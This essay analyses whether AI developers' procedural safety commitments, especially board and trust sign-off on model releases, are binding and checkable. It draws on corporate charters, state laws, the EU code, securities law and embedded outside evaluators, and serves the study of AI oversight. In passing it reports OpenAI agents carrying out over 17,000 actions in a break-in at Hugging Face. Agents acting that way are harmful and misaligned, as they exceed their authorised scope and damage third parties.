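One likely reason is that planning turns up cheap fixes. Suppose an engineer has to list every point at which a plant loses solvent, and discovers that a $500 lid would save $5,000 of solvent a year. The plant had gone without the lid because nobody had looked for the losses, not because anyone objected to buying it. An AI company that had to list everyone with access to its model weights might similarly find accounts it should have closed months ago.

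Planning also gives insiders standing to object. Without a plan, an engineer who worries about a leak has to interrupt a busy manager and may seem difficult. When the law requires a review, raising the leak is part of the engineer's job, and the manager has to write some answer in the document. Anthropic's staff seem to have used their report on the ASL-3 protections this way.

The evidence has weaknesses. Bennear's main result is measured in pounds of chemicals, so a plant could improve by cutting a large amount of something fairly harmless. In King and Lenox's weighting, a pound of arsenic counts the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The data also leave out plants below a reporting threshold. Under the federal rules, for example, a factory that cuts its yearly use of a listed chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can stop reporting its releases, which then appear to fall to zero.

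*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The effect is also a well-measured example of how thresholds can affect data, in an industry where the quantity is far easier to measure than an AI model's abilities.

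The states' rules differed from Responsible Care in ways that may explain the better result. They were legally binding, while joining Responsible Care was voluntary. They also required a specific task, a review of the production process, whereas a Responsible Care member could make progress on any of 100 practices. In their survey *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese concluded that flexible rules can sometimes work but that their results vary a good deal.

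Stavins and Miller's report also describes when planning rules should cost less than other rules for the same reduction in risk: when companies differ greatly, when the risk is hard to measure, when regulators would need a great deal of information to write detailed rules, and when the extent of the danger is uncertain. AI development meets all of these conditions. Unfortunately, Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling when a risk is hard to measure. Regulators may therefore find it hardest to tell whether companies have planned seriously in the cases where there is most reason to rely on planning.

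Companies also run out of cheap fixes. Planning can help staff find measures that pay for themselves, such as a lid, but delaying a profitable model will not be one of them. Bennear's findings therefore better support requiring staff to write a thorough account of risks and safeguards than requiring a final board vote on a release, because the choices left for directors after planning are mostly expensive ones.

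### Public promises that companies grow into

A company may adopt a procedure for appearances and end up following it. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studies this possibility in the Equator Principles, a standard banks use to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, before financing them. The paper examines the stories that banks and their critics told about the standard, and how it moved from formal adoption towards general acceptance.

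In rough outline, the entrapment in the title begins when a bank signs up for the sake of its reputation and talks about its principles in public. Campaigners then quote its words back to it whenever it finances a destructive project. New employees take the words at face value, and managers who have repeatedly defended the principles find it awkward to treat them as empty. Each step makes it harder for the bank to do nothing, even if nobody there ever decided to take the standard seriously.

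Meyer and Rowan, who explained how procedures become ceremonies, also gave a reason why a ceremony can be useful. In their account, people who publicly display confidence in a structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". They thought such displays might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts.

However, Haack and colleagues studied how people talked, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in lending. The trap can also fail, as it did with Anthropic's promise to pause. Talk may bind a company more reliably to an easy procedure than to a burdensome one, because the company would rather follow an easy procedure than face the embarrassment of dropping it.

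### What a board that never refuses tells an observer

Suppose two companies each send 20 models to their boards, and both boards approve all 20. At the first company, three of the models had serious flaws that the directors missed. At the second, managers also started with three flawed models, but they knew the directors would ask hard questions, so they repaired two and replaced the third with a sound one before the review. The two boards have identical approval records, even though the first board's review was useless and the second's prevented three bad releases.

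The chairs of bank risk committees who said they rarely disagreed with management could have been describing either of the boards in the example. A high count of refusals is no easier to interpret. A board that refuses three models out of 20 may be strict, or its managers may have stopped checking their own work because they leave that to the directors. The same thing may have happened at banks where a new chief risk officer made other managers less careful.

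To tell whether board sign-off has become a formality, one needs to know what happened before the vote. The company could keep a dated list of known problems from the day a team first proposes a release, and compare it with the list on the day the file reaches the board. If teams fix more problems or withdraw more releases once the board starts reviewing them, and make repairs faster as the meeting approaches, the prospect of review is probably having an effect. If the lists barely change and the directors ask for nothing, it probably isn't. It would also help to check whether the file mentioned problems that emerged after release.

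A company could also test its reviewers by having staff outside the launch team prepare a realistic file with a serious flaw and reveal the exercise after the vote. If the directors missed the flaw in ten files out of ten, the company could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than about 26% of such flaws. If they caught five out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Ten files are enough to expose a very poor review but not to measure a decent one precisely. A review that scored poorly could still be useful, since in the earlier example of a weak board most of the benefit came from staff who took more care.

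A company could measure that extra care by randomly assigning its many small updates to either a full review or its ordinary process, since major releases are too rare for such a comparison. It would tell each team at the start which to expect, and testers who did not know the assignment would count the flaws in each update before any reviewer saw it. If updates from teams expecting a full review had fewer flaws, deterrence would be the likely reason. The effect might be weaker for a major launch, when a team has far more to lose by waiting.

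## What makes a commitment binding and lets outsiders check it

Whether a company keeps a procedural commitment that gets in the way of a launch depends on who besides its managers can insist on it, and on what those people can see. A company that tests whether its board catches planted flaws, for example, could keep the results private and, if they were embarrassing, abolish the board vote. The weakest commitments are in policies that managers can change alone. Stronger ones need the directors' consent to change, or are written into a corporate charter, an agreement with a public official or a statute.

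### Policies the company can rewrite

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of the weaker forms of commitment because Leadership decides on changes to it. If managers promised a board vote in it, they could later delete the promise themselves. Employees, customers and critics could protest but would have no formal way to stop them. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced returns.

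Anthropic's rule is somewhat stronger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. There is no public sign that the board has ever refused a change.

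Some revisions tightened the rules. The July 2026 update, for example, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But the same update narrowed the group entitled to a fully unredacted copy from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

The rule's main gap is that it requires no notice. Directors could loosen a standard and the company could release a model under it the same day. A waiting period would help. For example, a change that weakens a commitment might take effect only after 90 days, unless the LTBT agreed that it was urgent. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. A waiting period would have made it either seek the trustees' agreement or release the model under the stricter standard.

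Inside the company, enforcement depends largely on staff. Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who knew that a required approval was missing could therefore report it, but the company would still decide how to respond.

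### A trust that chooses the directors

A charter is harder to change than a policy because amending it requires a shareholder vote and because it governs who sits on the board. Anthropic's charter gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) a special share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains that the trust can use this share to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

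*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from the approvals and outside reviews that the RSP assigns to them, the trustees influence a release through the directors they choose. If those directors approved a reckless launch, the trustees could replace them, though probably too late to stop that launch. The trust has appointed directors, most recently Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, but it has not publicly removed any.

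Four of the five trustee positions were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters more for approving a Risk Report than for choosing directors. The trustees must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role.

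Vacancies can also deprive the trust of its board majority. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left its appointees level with the three directors chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had voted on a release that month, all three trust-appointed directors could have opposed it and lost. Amodei would have approved the plan as chief executive and then cast the deciding vote for it as a director. A sign-off rule should prevent this, for example by requiring a majority of the trust's appointees to agree.

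#### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. A new founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and the shares sold to the public carry the other 49.9%. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this general vote elects three of the seven directors, while the trust still elects the other four. One of those four seats has an extra approval requirement.

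The listing therefore left the trust's majority in place but changed who could overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls this arrangement a kill switch. In their post, loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Since the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it is well protected from outside investors but less so from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

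The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust may become more powerful as founders leave.

Fried and Reiter use the history of Ben & Jerry's to defend the kill switch. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a self-perpetuating group of independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

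OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in 2023, when nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. On this argument, guardians who know investors can remove them will avoid fights they would lose anyway. Fried told Fortune that Anthropic's guardians could push things in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far" (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

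Fried and Reiter draw on only three companies, and Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced a serious conflict. Their argument is also weaker for safety than for a brand's politics, because a trust that backs down whenever investors object strongly would be least useful when a dangerous release is worth the most money. But the OpenAI case shows that a formal power may be unusable if staff oppose its use. A required vote on each release could be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because directors could delay one model without starting a fight over who runs the company.

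Listing also brought in money and added pressure. According to Zinner, Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after September 2026, or nearly $200 million a day. Directors know about those bills when they are asked to hold back a profitable model. But the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, so it could easily afford a delay of several weeks.

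Public shareholders did gain one right, to sue if Anthropic's directors fail to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The directors have this duty because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if they own 2% of the company, but for a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so 2% would have cost roughly $30 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. Listing has therefore made such a suit possible for thousands of investors.

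Shareholders would find such a lawsuit difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts and not one that every sensible person would reject. A recorded board vote on a thick file would help them prove they met it, even if they had not understood the file. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough shares.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

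OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object when it reorganised in October 2025. The Not For Private Gain campaign had opposed an earlier version of the plan. It argued that the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's mission because the nonprofit's board fully controlled the business, and the campaigners feared that a restructuring would end this control.

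Under OpenAI's final settlement, directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and California signed a memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

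The SSC's power to act below a threshold is valuable. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though no published threshold required it to. If management had wanted to release the model, the SSC could have stopped it without first proving that the Preparedness Framework applied. OpenAI's managers can edit the framework on their own, but they cannot remove this power that way.

The agreement still lets the committee reverse a decision and does not require its consent for every release. If the committee failed to read a file and a harmful model came out, an attorney general would have difficulty identifying which term OpenAI had broken. Attorneys general could enforce the committee's authority if management ignored an order to halt, but they would find it much harder to make the committee use that authority well.

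Neither attorney general has publicly taken OpenAI to court over these terms. Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in was a reason to look closely. OpenAI's agents had carried out more than 17,000 actions in one weekend during the attack, which Hugging Face reported to the police. The campaigners listed the decisions that led to the attack, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing, and argued that the commitments covered exactly those decisions.

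Fried doubts that the arrangement constrains anyone more than the old one did. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the board of the business. He would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement when it had trouble selling shares at a good price. But an elected official would have to agree to the change and could face questions about it, which is more protection than any purely internal policy offers.

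### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the process.

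None of those duties requires a company to hold a board vote or employ a minimum number of safety staff. The part of SB 53 that comes closest to involving directors is its whistleblower protections. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about catastrophic risk, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter.

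The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. These violations don't carry prison time, and members of the public cannot bring the case themselves. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which means the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

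This could make board sign-off legally binding. If a developer wrote into its SB 53 framework that the board must approve every model above a threshold, releasing one without a vote would break the law. The violation would also be fairly simple to prove, since the attorney general would need only the release date and the board's minutes, not expert opinion on whether the model was dangerous.

But a company chooses what to put in the framework SB 53 requires, and the penalty is a reason to put in less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy partly so that the RSP can focus on the most important measures without covering every legal duty. There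 may be good reasons for this split, but it leaves most of the detailed promises, including the rule on board and LTBT approval, outside the document that the state can enforce.

A developer may also change its SB 53 framework without the state's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law therefore binds a company to a promise only while that promise remains in its framework, much as Anthropic's own amendment rule does.

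New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue level. They will have to publish and follow frameworks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for developers by November 2026.

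Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, starts at the same time and resembles the other two. Its important addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first among the states. An auditor can easily establish whether a required vote took place, but Gallagher objects that this is worth little if the framework's requirements are undemanding. She argues that an audit of Anthropic's compliance framework would probably find few breaches because the framework was designed to be easy to meet.

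#### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they meet these duties by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Of the four regimes, the code deals most directly with how a company organises itself. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, and for giving independent assurance that the process works. The board or another suitable independent body can take on the oversight role. The management body must also ensure that the people responsible have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

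The code does not define "appropriate" with a number, so it requires staffing but sets no minimum. It also does not require directors to approve individual models. A company could comply with a well-run committee of executives below the board, provided someone suitably independent oversaw the system. Still, a regulator could ask how the company had decided that its resources were sufficient, whereas nobody could formally ask OpenAI that about the computing power it promised in 2023.

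Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The fine would be for breaching the Act. Departing from the code is not an offence, though it would make compliance with the Act harder to show.

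#### Enforcement so far

No fine for breaking a safety framework appears to have been made public under any of these laws, two of which have yet to take effect. In the best-known case, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI denied the allegation. Gallagher notes that no independent body could settle the dispute before the model shipped.

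She would like AI developers to have standards like those for company accounts, which a private board of experts writes under a federal regulator's supervision. She cites Dean Ball for the opposing view. He thinks SB 53 is better for prescribing so little, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best practice. Ball's point is stronger for technical safeguards than for approval procedures. A requirement that directors see the test results before a vote is unlikely to become outdated when a new model comes out.

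Congress could also override the state AI laws. The White House recommended this in March 2026, without proposing a federal duty to publish a framework.

### Misleading investors and customers

A voluntary promise can gain legal force if people rely on a false statement about it. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors on important matters. The standard is strictest for the document in which a company first offers shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's November finding that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress appeared in an amendment to its filing, so investors could sue over it if it proved misleading.

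Regulators have already applied these rules to claims about safety. In 2022 the SEC accused Boeing of misleading investors after the first 737 MAX crash. It said the company had assured them that the aircraft was safe while knowing of a continuing problem with the flight-control software. Boeing settled for $200 million and its former chief executive for $1 million, and neither admitted the SEC's findings.

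Courts are more lenient about aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned over breaches of its ethics code. The judges thought such a code expressed the company's hopes and did not guarantee compliance. Courts would probably treat the "public goals" in Anthropic's Roadmap similarly. A statement that "we believe the risk is acceptable" is an opinion. It can mislead if the speaker does not believe it or leaves out important facts about its basis, but this is hard to prove.

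Documents can confirm or contradict each part of a statement such as "The board approved this model on 3 September after reading the outside testers' report." Procedural statements like this, when companies make them, are therefore easier to enforce through securities law than most claims about safety. The risk is that lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them.

Investors are also an odd group to rely on, because they must show a financial loss. If the company skips an approval, investors may lose nothing unless something goes wrong and the share price falls. They have no claim if a safety failure harms outsiders while the company prospers.

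Consumer law covers promises to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements, and it has done so when companies broke their own voluntary privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled and accepted an order, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC found that it had violated the order. An AI company that advertised a safety review it did not carry out could likewise face an order, and then a penalty if it violated that order. States can bring similar cases. The Associated Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to its users.

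### Outsiders with access

Enforcement by any of these people requires evidence, most of which is inside the company. One of the two kinds of outside review in Anthropic's RSP is a yearly check of procedural compliance, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result. Outsiders therefore may not learn whether the chief executive approved a Risk Report on time or whether the directors received the internal criticism with it.

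The other is a review of a Risk Report's substance. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They assess whether the reasoning is sound, say whether they disagree with the main claims, and check whether the redactions in the public version hide anything that matters to the disagreement. Anthropic lets them publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how it treated them.

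Anthropic has declared that its threshold for automated AI research has been met, so this review is now compulsory for any heavily redacted report on models past the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report is redacted heavily enough to qualify, so none of them alone can prevent the review.

#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

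METR published its first major findings on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

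That second finding is the best evidence so far that outside access can correct a company's account of itself. Anthropic had reviewed the August report internally, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it. Outsiders who could read internal data reached a less reassuring conclusion and were free to announce it. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. METR may have influenced that declaration, but the company could have been preparing the finding for weeks.

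Readers still have to take much of METR's estimate on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic thought the details could help other developers speed up AI research, which is a reasonable safety concern. But even a short redaction can remove the evidence that an independent expert would most want to see. METR was at least able to report that this had happened.

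Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Access also doesn't guarantee that examiners will notice a problem. The main regulator of JPMorgan's bank had about 65 examiners on site when the company lost $6 billion in 2012.

#### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

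The right to ask for a delay matters because a report that criticises a model a month after launch can improve the next review but comes too late to inform the directors' vote on that model. The agreed scope also matters, since researchers engaged to study a model's internal workings may have no reason to see the minutes of the SSC. Nothing announced so far makes any assessor responsible for checking whether OpenAI followed its own approval steps. A company could fix this with little effort by giving one assessor the approval file for every major release and permission to publish a single sentence stating whether the required people had approved the model before its release.

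Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic was willing to embed evaluators on its own but wanted other measures to slow frontier AI development to apply across the industry. Unlike a pause, letting six people read internal documents does not give a competitor several months' lead.

### Scoring companies from public information

Without access, researchers can only grade what companies disclose. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani wrote a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies' public behaviour against the eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

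A zero means that the company published nothing the researchers could credit, perhaps because describing its defences would help thieves. The company may still protect its weights. The researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Until companies do so, a score like this will reflect both their conduct and how much they publish, with no way to separate the two.

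The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgement. The institute's staff gather public evidence and send companies a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts gives letter grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent loss of control over very capable AI. Experts can notice that an impressive policy contains a large loophole, which a checklist may miss. However, reasonable panels could grade the same company differently, and they couldn't find out from public sources whether directors had asked a difficult question.

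### What a record of approval would contain

A developer could make its sign-off much easier to check by publishing a short record of each decision. The entries in this example are invented.

| Entry | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Directors got the file on 2 March and voted on 16 March; launch on 30 March | Whether they had time to read it and staff had time to fix anything |
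| Evidence seen | Risk assessment, full report by outside testers, list of 11 known problems | Whether a problem that emerged later was already in the file |
| Conditions | No general access until the filter blocks 99% of test requests | Whether the company met the condition before launch |
| Dissent | Six in favour, one against, because testing lasted only nine days | Whether events proved the objector right, and whether later tests lasted longer |
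| Exceptions | One required test postponed until 30 April, approved by the chair | How often the company makes exceptions and whether they end on time |

A company can publish such a record without revealing how its model works. OpenAI could have published one for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, and readers would have known whether the SSC voted on the model, discussed it or only heard about it.

A list of known problems may help attackers decide where to look, so the public version might give only their number and severity. Directors who expect their dissent to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit may express fewer doubts, and the company's lawyers may make the minutes as bland as possible.

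In 1993, members of the US central bank's interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept verbatim transcripts of their meetings, and that the public would be able to read them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares the committee's discussions before and after this discovery. Afterward, the less experienced members, who had the most reason to worry about their reputations, came better prepared and used more data, but took less part in back-and-forth debate. The researchers thought the better preparation was probably the larger effect.

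The delayed publication used by monetary policy committees would suit an AI company fairly well, although those committees have no competitors trying to read their files. The company could publish the date, vote and conditions immediately, and the reasons for dissent, without names, after a year or two. An outside assessor could read the full record immediately, so the delay would protect directors from publicity without shielding the company from scrutiny.

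The company could also prove that it had not rewritten the record after the vote. On the day of the vote, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the directors' file, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing a single word produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string if the file includes some random text. An assessor or court that later obtained the file could recalculate the string and compare the two. A match would show that the company held the same file on the day of the vote, but not that anybody had read it.
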